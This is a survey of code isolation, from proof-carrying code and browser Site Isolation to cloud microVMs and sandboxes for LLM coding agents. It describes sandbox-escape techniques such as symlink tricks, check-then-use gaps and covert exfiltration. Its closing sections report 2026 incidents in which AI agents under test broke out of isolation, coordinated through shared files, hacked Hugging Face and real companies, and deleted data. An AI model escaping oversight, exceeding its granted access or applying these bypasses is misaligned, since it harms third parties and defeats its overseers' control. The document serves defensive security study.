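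Necula and Lee ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. Because the proofs were checked in advance, the filters needed no safety checks while running. They were about ten times as fast as the standard BSD Packet Filter, which interpreted each filter's instructions and checked them as it went, and about 25% faster than machine code with added memory checks. The TCP filter made up the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD Packet Filter, and after 28,000 compared with the added checks. The network carried roughly 1,000 packets per second, so this took about 1.2 seconds in the first case and 28 in the second.

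### Why it stayed rare

These filters were short and had no loops. Proving something about a loop requires an invariant, a condition that holds on every pass, and finding one often takes human insight. Necula and Lee had to write the invariants by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine. The routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's C version, but few programmers would do this work for ordinary software. The code's producer also had to make the effort, while the host got most of the safety. Proofs could in principle grow exponentially with program length, although this did not happen in the experiments.

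Writing an adequate policy was also difficult. A packet filter that rejects every packet satisfies all of Necula and Lee's rules, and so does one that accepts the wrong packets. Ruling these out requires a formal specification of what the filter should do, and most software has no such specification. Jansen and Karygiannis noted in 1999 that there was no standard way to express even a basic safety policy.

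Linux later took a different approach with eBPF, a descendant of the BSD Packet Filter that lets users run small programs in the kernel for networking and monitoring. A verifier in the kernel analyzes each program itself instead of checking a proof supplied with it. The verifier follows the paths the program could take, tracking what each register might hold, such as a pointer to the packet or a number from 0 to 63. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access stays in bounds and that the program ends. It therefore also rejects some safe programs, which programmers have to rewrite in a form the verifier can follow.

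This spares programmers from writing proofs, but it puts a complicated analysis into the host's trusted computing base. The eBPF verifier has thousands of lines of code, and mistakes in it have let attackers take control of the kernel. In a flaw disclosed in 2021, the verifier miscalculated ranges after certain 32-bit operations, which let a hostile program read and write memory out of bounds. Many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs. Even so, eBPF is widely used, unlike proof-carrying code, probably because programmers find it easier to satisfy an automatic tool than to supply a proof.

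### Public registries of agent skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions for an LLM agent, often with scripts for it to run. Anthropic's Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025. By January 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) had collected 98,380 of them from two community registries, which index skills that anyone can publish. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that 157 of the collected skills, or 0.16%, were confirmed as malicious.

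Other surveys give very different figures. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that the platform's signals had labelled more than 30% of the skills it gathered from the registry ClawHub as suspicious or malicious. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and identified 82 that concealed a harmful payload behind a useful function. A label can reflect only suspicion, and some skills look dangerous because they are security testing tools. The confirmed counts are more reliable but leave out whatever the researchers' detectors missed.

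Some registries scan the skills they publish, with limited success. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven registries, 262 of them in three registries that scanned skills or claimed to check them. Constantin's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026) reported that a security firm's harmless test skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The firm said the skill reached 26,000 agents.

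Signatures would help users distinguish a known publisher's skill from an imitation, but users don't know most publishers. The 6,309 listings in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) came from 2,392 publishers. Blocking a bad publisher may not work for long, because *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found attackers republishing the same malicious skill under new names.

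Attackers can also add malicious code in an update. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign in which attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The attackers could have signed every version, so a valid signature would not have revealed the change. A harness that accepted only reviewed versions, identified by their exact hashes, would have refused the update.

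A signature may also cover too little of the code that runs. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (November 2026) described imitations of popular coding skills that included a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater started, it loaded the attacker's library from the same folder, and the library installed a trojan. One of the skills was still listed with three security audits marked as passed.

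*MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that an attack can be in a skill's description, instructions or scripts, so the publisher should sign the whole folder, including the text. Tool servers are harder to cover because their operators can change what a remote service does without sending the user a new package. Chen and colleagues found that research on agent security still makes little use of signing, although the technique is mature.

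### Approval prompts

Many harnesses require the user's approval before running a command, much as Internet Explorer did before running a control. The 93% approval rate that Chen and Lin cite suggests that users seldom refuse, but it doesn't show how carefully they read the requests. An attentive user would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. A better test would mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and count how many users approve the harmful ones.

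Prompts are still likely to work poorly. As with ActiveX, a prompt interrupts work the user wants done, and refusing it may stop that work. A coding agent may ask many times in an hour, and the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. For example, "run the tests" executes whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just rewritten them. A harness can ask only about actions such as payments and let a sandbox limit the rest, so users have fewer and clearer decisions to make.

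### AI-written proofs and what the user wants

AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs and propose loop invariants, which removes much of the labour that proof-carrying code required. The method suits an unreliable author because the checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. When Chris's agent writes a program to compare fares, it could attach a proof that the program reads only the fare data, sends nothing over the network and finishes. If the check failed, the harness would prompt the agent to try again.

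Proofs still take work because agents often write Python or shell commands that depend on large libraries, and a proof about such code needs a precise mathematical description of everything it calls. For a program that runs once, a sandbox can impose the same limits without a proof. Proofs are more worthwhile for a component that many agents rely on for a long time, such as the harness, as in L3M.

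The host also has to choose the policy, or at least understand it. A producer who writes both the policy and the proof can pick a policy that every program satisfies. An AI system could do this by accident, for example by leaving out a condition it found hard to prove.

No one has a formal policy for "does what the user wants". For Chris's flight, a policy could require one seat, a charge of at most $400, and the lowest total price among the fares received. A program could provably meet this policy and still book a 5 a.m. departure with two stops, which Chris would have refused. A rule about departure times would fix only that case, and Chris may not know how much a direct flight is worth to him until he sees the prices. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can write a complete specification for agents beforehand, partly because users' requests are often underspecified.

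A proof also takes the program's inputs as given. If American's tool server reports a false baggage fee, a correct program will choose the wrong flight. A verification-condition generator also cannot process a skill's written instructions, because English has no fixed rule for what each sentence will make a model do. It is much easier to formalize limits on the agent's effects, such as a maximum charge or a list of addresses it may contact, and a host can enforce these limits without knowing which flight Chris would prefer.

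## Isolation enforced from outside the program: browsers and clouds

A host can limit what a program does without understanding it. The approach to mobile code that has lasted is to assume the code is hostile and confine it within a boundary it cannot alter. Java's Security Manager fell short of this because it shared memory with the applets it controlled. Browsers and cloud providers now use stronger boundaries, which differ in how much the confined code still shares with other code on the same machine.

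### Software fault isolation

An operating system normally keeps programs apart by running them in separate processes. Each process has its own address space, so it cannot address another's memory. In the early 1990s, a call between processes took 100 to 1,000 times as long as an ordinary procedure call. Applications therefore often loaded other companies' extensions into their own process, where a bug could damage anything in that process. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) mention the publishing program Quark XPress, which seemed unreliable to users when a third party's extension corrupted its data.

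Wahbe and colleagues kept the extension in the same process but changed its machine code so that it could write only to its own block of memory. All addresses in a block start with the same digits. Before each write whose destination it cannot check in advance, the compiler inserts two instructions. One clears the leading digits of the address, and the other sets them to those of the extension's block.

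Suppose the extension's data occupies the addresses from 0x00500000 to 0x005FFFFF, where "0x" marks a number in base 16. The extension tries to write to 0x0071A2B4, which belongs to another part of the application:

0x0071A2B4 AND 0x000FFFFF = 0x0001A2B4

0x0001A2B4 OR 0x00500000 = 0x0051A2B4

The write lands at 0x0051A2B4, inside the extension's own data. It may break the extension, but it doesn't affect the rest of the application. An address already in the block stays the same.

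The inserted code masks jump addresses in the same way, confining them to a separate block for code. A hostile extension could still jump past the inserted instructions to the write itself. The inserted code therefore keeps the masked address in a register that no other instruction in the extension may change. A jump straight to the write then uses an address left over from earlier masking, which is also inside the data block. When the host loads the extension, a verifier confirms that the code follows these rules, so the host need not trust the compiler or the author. As with proof-carrying code, the host checks the program itself, but the rules are simple enough that nobody has to supply a proof.

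The extension can leave its block only through a table of entry points that the host provides. If it needs a system call, trusted code outside the block decides whether to make it.

Masking writes and jumps slowed a set of C programs by an average of 4.3% on two types of computer. This version lets the extension read all of the application's memory, which is acceptable for a buggy extension but not for a hostile one that could steal a password. Masking reads as well raised the average slowdown to 21.8% on one machine and 17.6% on the other. In return, a call into the extension took only 1.1 microseconds on the slower machine, compared with about 205 for an exchange between two processes through the operating system. When Wahbe and colleagues isolated the extensions of a database in this way, its queries slowed by 1.7% to 5.7%. They estimated that separate processes would have slowed the queries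 by 19% to 39%.

### From Native Client to WebAssembly

Two of the inventors soon applied the technique to mobile code for the web. *Omniware*, by Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe, describes the system. However, the original method did not work on the x86 processors in most personal computers. *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, by McCamant and Morrisett, explains that it suited only RISC processors, whose instructions typically all have the same length. On an x86 processor, a jump into the middle of a long instruction can make the processor read the remaining bytes as a different instruction, which the verifier did not check. McCamant and Morrisett solved this by padding the code into fixed-size chunks and allowing indirect jumps only to the start of a chunk.

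Google used a similar rule in Native Client, which let Chrome run x86 programs from web pages. *Native Client* combines software fault isolation with a runtime that controls the program's access to the rest of the computer. Versions for other processors slowed programs by an average of less than 5% on ARM and 7% on 64-bit x86. The other major browser makers did not adopt Native Client, and in 2017 Google announced that it would retire most of it in favour of WebAssembly, which all the major browser makers supported.

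WebAssembly is a compact instruction format for an imaginary machine that compilers can produce from C, C++, Rust and other languages. A WebAssembly module normally keeps its data in one long array of bytes, called linear memory. Its instructions refer to positions in this array rather than to addresses in the process, and the browser's engine makes sure that every position lies within the array. The module cannot read or overwrite its own instructions. It starts with no access to files or the network and can use only the functions its host passes to it, much as a restricted Tcl script could use only the commands in its interpreter.

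These rules protect the host from the module, but they do not protect the module from its own bugs. A C program can write past the end of one variable into the next, and so can the compiled module, because both variables are in the same array. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel) found that many classic flaws that attackers can no longer exploit in native programs are exploitable again in WebAssembly. Native compilers add defences such as stack canaries, secret values next to a function's data that reveal an overflow when they change. *Fuzzm* (Lehmann, Torp and Pradel, 2021) notes that WebAssembly lacks this protection, which makes some flaws easier to exploit than in native code.

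Suppose a photo site decodes pictures with a WebAssembly module compiled from C. A malformed picture overflows a buffer and overwrites a caption that the module is about to pass to the page. If the page inserts the caption as HTML, the attacker's script runs with the site's rights. The WebAssembly engine worked correctly, and the overflow stayed within the module's memory.

### The same-origin policy and Site Isolation

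A browser runs code from many strangers at once, often while the user is logged in to a bank or an email account. Under the same-origin policy, a script can generally read only pages from its own origin, which is the combination of a scheme (such as HTTPS), a host name and a port number. A script from news.example can display a page from bank.example in a frame, but it cannot read the account balance shown there.

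Chrome and several other browsers split into multiple processes about ten years before Site Isolation. In Chromium, Chrome's open-source base, a privileged browser process handles files, saved passwords and other sensitive resources. Renderer processes parse pages and run scripts inside an operating-system sandbox, so an attacker who took over a renderer needed another flaw to install malware. But one renderer could hold pages from several sites, and its own code enforced the same-origin policy between them, so an attacker who took it over could access all of those sites' data.

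*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google removed this weakness by giving each renderer pages from only one site. A site is broader than an origin. It consists of the scheme and the registered domain, so mail.bank.example and www.bank.example belong to the same site. Google chose this wider unit because up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets pages on related hosts change their origin and share data. The frame from bank.example now runs in a different process from the news page around it. If the news page's renderer requests the bank's cookies, the browser process refuses and can shut down the renderer, since a correctly working renderer would not have made the request.

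The news page could still request the bank's account data as though it were a picture. The picture would fail to display, but the data would have arrived in the news page's process. Chrome therefore withholds other sites' HTML, XML and JSON files, the formats most likely to contain private data. Many sites label their files incorrectly, so Chrome also inspects the beginning of a file before blocking it. Relying on the labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses and broken many pages, while the inspection reduced the share blocked to below 1%. Keeping those pages working means that some private files still get through. At the time of the study, Chrome did not withhold images, video or scripts from other sites.

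### Why Spectre forced secrets into separate processes

Google began this work to contain bugs in the renderer. The work became urgent in January 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of attacks that can read a process's memory without exploiting any bug in the browser.

Suppose a hostile script has an array of 100 items and requests item 5,000,000. The browser's check is correct and will reject the request, but to save time, the processor predicts the result and starts on the next instructions before the check finishes. The attacker has already made many valid requests, so the processor predicts that this one is valid too. It reads whatever byte is at that position, perhaps part of a password, and uses the byte's value to choose one of 256 entries in a second array to load. When the check fails, the processor discards its results, but the chosen entry stays in its cache, a small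 and very fast memory. The script then measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

Browser makers made clocks less precise, in some cases down to a millisecond, so that scripts could not measure the timing difference. But scripts can build their own timers, or amplify the delay until a coarse clock can measure it. The makers also changed their JavaScript compilers, for example by masking array positions much as Wahbe and colleagues masked addresses. This slowed some programs by up to 15%, and new variants of the attack that the compilers did not block kept appearing. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the approach was impractical.

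The remaining defence was to assume that a script can read everything in its process, and to keep other sites' secrets out of that process. Mozilla reached the same conclusion for Firefox. The Hacker News (2021) reported that an engineer called process separation the only way to provide the necessary memory protection. Related attacks can also cross between processes or into the kernel, and Site Isolation relies on the operating system and the processor to stop them.

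Site Isolation increased Chrome's total memory use by 9% to 13% among real users. The median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each one was smaller, and tabs from the same site could share a renderer. Memory use rose more for single pages with many embedded frames. In a laboratory test, one gaming site that needed ten renderers used 89% more memory. The time until a page first displayed content rose by at most 2.25%. Site Isolation allowed Chrome to restore the precise clocks and remove the compiler defences.

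The design also addressed the renderer bugs that had prompted it. Reis and colleagues counted 94 reported bugs from 2014 to 2018 that let one site read another's pages. Site Isolation stops such bugs from exposing data, except data it doesn't cover. Reports of these bugs fell from nine in the six months before deployment to two in the six months after, but these are small numbers, and researchers may have moved on to other targets, including Site Isolation itself. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, desktop Chrome isolates all sites by default from version 67, while Android Chrome, from version 77, isolates only sites that users log in to.

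### Containers and gVisor

Cloud providers face the same problem with customers' programs, which can be in any language and may need a complete Linux system. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files, network and other processes on a computer. Containers start quickly and waste little memory because they all use the host's kernel. That kernel also separates them from each other, so a single flaw in it can compromise every customer on the server, as *Aquifer* (2026) points out. Operators can block system calls that a container doesn't need, but a realistic container may need hundreds, and blocking too many breaks programs.

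Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary process written mostly in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. When a program in the container tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and the Sentry handles it, making its own, more limited calls to the host when necessary. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that this reduces exposure to flaws in the host's kernel but makes system calls slower. The Sentry also lacks some of Linux's system calls, so gVisor can't run some programs that ordinary containers can, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025).

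### Firecracker microVMs

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization features isolate it from the host. A program called a virtual machine monitor sets it up and imitates devices such as disks and network cards. Amazon Web Services (AWS) used virtual machines to separate customers in the first version of Lambda, a service that runs customers' functions on demand. Inside each customer's virtual machine, containers separated that customer's functions from each other. Ordinary virtual machines were too slow and too large for AWS to give every function its own.

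*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the monitor that AWS built to solve this. The principle behind it, according to AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*, is to treat customers' workloads as both sacred and malicious. Firecracker's small virtual machines, or microVMs, omit everything that Lambda does not need, including USB, displays and sound. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) reports that Firecracker has 50,000 lines of Rust, compared with more than 1.4 million lines for QEMU, a widely used general-purpose monitor. Firecracker still relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, so its trusted computing base is larger than its own code.

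A summary of the paper, also titled *Firecracker* (2020), gives a start-up time of about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the request to create the microVM. jvns.ca's *Firecracker* (2021) describes waiting about a minute for an ordinary cloud virtual machine. The memory overhead is about 3 MB per microVM, against 131 MB with QEMU. A server with 1 TB of memory has room for about 8,000 functions of 128 MB each. Giving each function its own virtual machine would add about 24 GB of overhead with Firecracker, but with QEMU it would add more than the server's entire 1 TB.

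Disk access was the main weakness. Firecracker managed about 13,000 operations per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. A wrapper called the jailer confines the Firecracker process before the customer's code starts, so an attacker who breaks out of the microVM is still inside a sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that several companies that host LLM agents use the same kind of boundary.

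### Comparing the boundaries

Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) place containers, gVisor and Firecracker on a spectrum by how much of the operating system's work happens in the host's kernel rather than in the guest's own. The table adds the two boundaries that work inside or between processes.

| Boundary | What neighbours share | Trusted components | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault isolation | A process, the kernel and the hardware | The verifier, the host's entry points, the kernel and the processor | 4.3% slower for writes and jumps; about 20% slower if it also covers reads |
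| Site Isolation | The browser process, the kernel and the hardware | The browser process, the kernel and the processor | 9–13% more memory |
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | The whole kernel and the processor | Very little |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, behind a separate Sentry for each container, and the hardware | The Sentry, the parts of the kernel it uses and the processor | Slower system calls; some programs do not run |
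| Firecracker | The host's kernel, behind a separate guest kernel, and the hardware | Firecracker, KVM, the other parts of the host's kernel it uses and the processor | About 3 MB and 100–150 milliseconds per microVM; slower disk access |

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested products built on containers, gVisor and Firecracker in their default configurations. Under a heavy test load, the container's runtime made 62 different system calls to the host, gVisor made 41 and Firecracker made 13. Filters limited gVisor to 84 different calls and Firecracker to 55, while the container product had no such filter.

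They also checked whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited. It could reach five in gVisor, seven in the Firecracker product, 11 in the container and 12 in a product based on a different microVM, partly because that product exposed an interface for creating more virtual machines. Code that can reach a feature may still be unable to exploit it, and in a microVM the attack may affect only the guest's own kernel. Still, the results show that a product's settings can undo some of the benefit of a stronger boundary.

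Programs with separate kernels can still share resources that leak information. Linux keeps recently used file data in memory, in the page cache, and a program that times its own reads may be able to tell whether someone else has just used the same file. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* investigates such leaks across containers and virtual machines, and notes that gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of the host's files. None of these boundaries protects customers from the cloud operator, who controls the layer underneath.

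### Why browsers succeeded where applets failed

Browser sandboxes still have serious flaws. Google fixed eight Chrome vulnerabilities in 2025 that attackers were already exploiting, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). By 4 September 2026, it had fixed six more that year, the latest in the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly (Underhill, 2026, *Google’s Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026*). These counts include only attacks that someone noticed, and they don't measure how many people were affected. Browsers have nonetheless kept running strangers' code, although they dropped applets and Java eventually dropped the Security Manager.

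One reason is that web code has a narrower route to the rest of the computer. Java scattered its permission checks across its library. A web page can use a huge number of features, and Chrome has over 5 million lines of C++, according to a University of Washington guest lecture. But a renderer has to go through other processes to reach most things outside its sandbox. To get one of the user's files, for example, a page can have the browser display a file picker, and it receives only the file the user chooses. Browser makers also removed older routes, such as Flash and the plug-in interface that Java applets used.

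With these layers, an attacker usually needs more than one flaw. In June 2026, Google fixed a vulnerability that let a web page run the attacker's code inside the sandbox. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (2026), attackers had probably combined it with another flaw to escape. Another flaw exploited that year, in Chrome's graphics software, could be used only by someone who had already taken over a renderer (Help Net Security's *Google fixes Chrome zero-day with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-5281)* (2026)). By contrast, most of the Java exploits that Holzinger and colleagues studied bypassed the sandbox completely. An attacker who takes over a renderer can still do harm without escaping, because the renderer holds the data of the site it is displaying.

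Browsers also update themselves, while many people ran old versions of the Java plug-in for months or years. Google patched the first exploited Chrome flaw of 2026 within two days of receiving the report on 11 February, according to OODA Loop's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). Other fixes take longer, and a flaw that a researcher reported in late April was not fixed until June. Updates then take time to reach everyone, according to SC Media's *Google releases emergency update for fifth Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild* (2026). Patching times vary much more among cloud sandboxes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the underlying technologies usually had fixes ready when a flaw became public, but that products took anywhere from no time to more than 471 days to adopt them.

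All of this work depended on steady funding. Site Isolation took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed roughly 450,000 lines of code. Google had a reason to pay for it because its advertising business relies on people feeling safe enough to open unfamiliar pages. Applets never earned Sun or its successor Oracle comparable money, and by the time attacks on applets were common, web pages could do most of the same things.

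## Sandboxes for LLM agents and the incidents of 2026

A browser can keep a web page's code away from almost everything else on the computer. A coding agent has to edit the user's files, install packages and run tests, so its sandbox must allow more access. Many of the attacks researchers published in 2025 and 2026 used this permitted access without breaking the sandbox.

### How makers confine their agents

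Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combine command rules and approval prompts with an operating-system sandbox around the commands they run. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) built an imitation of this kind of sandbox for macOS. Commands inside it can read any file and start other programs, but they can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder and cannot use the network. The agent's own process runs outside the sandbox with the user's permissions.

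Sandbox defaults have varied between products. When Anthropic released Claude Code's command sandbox in October 2025, users had to turn it on, and sandboxed commands could reach approved sites through a proxy outside the sandbox. At that time, Codex sandboxed commands by default and blocked their network access.

OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent released in January 2025, used a browser on OpenAI's servers, which kept it away from the user's files. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome works in the user's browser. Site Isolation still separates pages from different sites, but the agent can read a page on one site and then act on another because it has the user's access to both.

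Nvidia's OpenShell, a system for running agents, has more layers than a typical command sandbox. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe its parts. The agent runs in a sandbox under a small process called the broker. A supervisor outside the sandbox, usually in another container, decides what the agent may contact. Suppose Chris's agent generates a command to run a program that reads saved fares and asks American's server for its baggage fees:

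| Stage | What happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model returns text requesting the command | None, since text alone has no effect |
| Harness | The harness prepares to run the command | Its command rules, and perhaps the user's approval |
| Container | The program starts inside the sandbox | The program sees only the container's files and processes |
| File access | The program opens the fare file | The kernel applies a list of permitted paths, using a Linux feature called Landlock |
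| Network request | The program tries to contact American | The kernel intercepts the call, and the broker passes it to the supervisor, which compares the destination with the user's policy |
| Credentials | The supervisor adds any key the request needs and opens the connection | The supervisor supplies a key only for a destination it has approved |
| Outer fence | The program tries to get around the broker | The container has no network route except the one to the supervisor |

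The harness runs inside the sandbox with the rest of the agent, so an attacker who takes over the agent can skip the harness's check. The later checks still apply, but several depend on the Linux kernel. If the supervisor's container shares that kernel, an agent that exploits a kernel flaw may be able to take over the supervisor.

### Recurring weaknesses

Many checks approve a name that later turns out to refer to something the checker did not expect. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file. In an attack that worked on six coding assistants, for example, a project contained a symbolic link to a file in the user's home folder. The approval dialog showed the link's name, but the assistant then changed the file in the home folder. Similarly, a harness may allow a command in the version-control program git because it normally just displays information, even though some of the command's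 options write files or run other programs.

A correct check can also be out of date by the time the program acts. Commey found two examples in the prototype of a new defence. In one, a reviewer let the agent read a harmless certificate through a link. The agent then pointed the link at a password file and used the same approval. In the other, a reviewer approved saving a spelling correction to the project's history, and the agent added a backdoor to the change before saving it. Operating-system researchers have known about such gaps between check and use for decades. An LLM agent can create them itself because it can run programs that rearrange its working folder.

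A trusted program outside the sandbox may later run a file that the agent was allowed to write inside it, and the file then runs with the user's rights. For example, some code editors run tasks from a project's settings when the user opens the folder, and git can run commands from a project's configuration. In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven sandbox escapes, most of which worked this way, according to Commey.

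A sandbox that limits writing but lets commands read everything exposes the user's keys and passwords. The agent's own process can then send them out, because the network restriction covers only the commands. Sandboxed commands in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could also reach a privileged background service on the same computer. A command that can control such a service needs no keys, because the service runs with its own privileges.

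### Checking the object instead of its name

Commey's defence, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), confines the whole agent, including the harness, in a kernel sandbox where it can't open project files, use the network or start programs. The agent can only send signed requests to a broker outside the sandbox. ZTAC's broker makes the decisions itself, unlike OpenShell's, which passes network requests to a supervisor.

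Suppose the agent asks to read config.txt, which is a link to the project's password file, .env. The broker follows the link and applies its rules for .env, which require approval, so it shows a reviewer the request "read .env". The approval can be used once, within ten minutes, and only for this agent, request and file. When the broker reads the file, it goes through the folders on the path to .env one at a time, refuses any link, and confirms that it has reached the file it checked.

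When the agent asks to run a program, the broker starts it in a second sandbox generated from the same rules. The program has no way to request approval, so this sandbox blocks any action the broker would have held for a reviewer. An agent that failed to open the password file directly therefore cannot read it by running a Python script.

Commey tested 74 scripted attacks against five configurations and measured how much ordinary work each configuration allowed. The work consisted of single operations, such as editing a file, and workflows, which were sequences of operations.

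| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for a reviewer | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to tools | 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist of tools | 66 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist with a command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| ZTAC's broker without the agent's sandbox | 12 | 13 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

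The suite included reconstructions of ten publicly disclosed attacks. The allowlist failed against all ten, and adding the command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review.

The broker alone did not meet the old requirement that every access pass through the reference monitor. Because the agent's process was not sandboxed, it could bypass the broker, read the user's login key, approve its own request and shorten the audit log. All ten attacks of this kind succeeded against the broker alone, and none succeeded against full ZTAC.

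The two attacks that defeated full ZTAC hid a secret in messages to a permitted address, which no check on destinations can prevent. The 14 attacks held for approval fail only if a person refuses them. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded. ZTAC shows the reviewer the real file, but users seldom refuse requests, so some of these attacks would probably get through. Commey did not test reviewers' accuracy.

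ZTAC's rules must also name the files that outside programs might run. A new editor feature needs a new rule, and no rule can detect whether a changed test file will do harm when the developer next runs the tests. Finding every gap is hard even for a specialist. Commey discovered eight flaws in the prototype while building the test suite, and seven were cases of the problem ZTAC was meant to solve.

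ZTAC was slow for some tasks but not prohibitively so. A brokered request took about 4 milliseconds, and starting Python took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. The ban on programs starting other programs is a larger obstacle, because many build tools work by starting other programs. The results come from one small Python project on macOS, with attacks chosen by the system's designer, so they are better evidence that the approach can work than of how often it would fail in use.

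### Moving the supervisor to a separate virtual machine

ZTAC trusts the operating system's kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to keep working after an agent has taken over the kernel it runs on, because agents have already escaped from both containers and virtual machines by exploiting bugs and misconfigurations.

Airlock runs the agent in one virtual machine and OpenShell's supervisor in another. Both are trusted execution environments, which the processor protects from each other and from the host's operating system. The agent's machine can reach files and the network only through two virtual devices, one for each, which the supervisor's machine operates. Even an agent that controls its entire machine has to send every file and network request to the supervisor, which applies the policy, adds credentials to approved requests and keeps the log.

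If an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine too, enforcement ends and the credentials are exposed. Airlock records evidence of its log entries in an external ledger, so an investigator can still detect changes to anything logged before the takeover.

The researchers built a prototype by modifying the firmware of Arm's design for protected virtual machines, and estimated its speed on a Radxa development board. File access and short network messages lost less than 15% of their performance. Network throughput fell by 51% to 70%, but the researchers expect this to have little effect on typical agent work. Versions for AMD and Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation.

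Airlock does not judge the purpose of a permitted action or address physical attacks. It also cannot close every covert channel, such as signalling to a cooperating host through the timing of requests. Its trusted computing base includes an operating-system kernel, the supervisor and the programs that imitate the two devices. These process whatever a hostile agent sends them, so a bug in any of them could undo the separation. The user's editor is outside both machines, so a harmful project file that the policy allowed the agent to write would still be dangerous when the user opened it.

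### OpenAI's isolation fails

In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had a container, and OpenAI controlled network access separately. Many tasks required software packages, which agents could fetch from Artifactory, an internal package store.

OpenAI's technical report traces the problem back to May. An agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents, but no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the store and failed, but left a file there. Other agents later left each other notes in files there, and by 26 May some had got online through a flaw in the store.

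On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

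Within two days, agents had found another unknown flaw in the store and were online again. They suspected Hugging Face might hold solutions to their evaluation tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed passwords and further flaws to run code on 41 of the company's production workers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face's report the next day.

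On 9 July, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls kept it off the internet until it used the package store to get past them. OpenAI afterwards required microVMs for these workloads, blocked all their outbound connections at first and removed the store from the environment. MicroVMs alone would not have prevented the break-in, so the container was not the decisive weakness.

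### Tests with open internet access

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, and the company later found a fourth from January. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

All four incidents happened in exercises where the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, so they did not have to defeat any isolation to reach the internet.

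Anthropic's September assessment describes what each model did:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
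- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down. It searched for another and broke into unrelated companies' systems, but stopped after recognizing that one of them was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access to measure what it could do with the tools available to a human attacker. They had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as Anthropic and OpenAI had in their tests.

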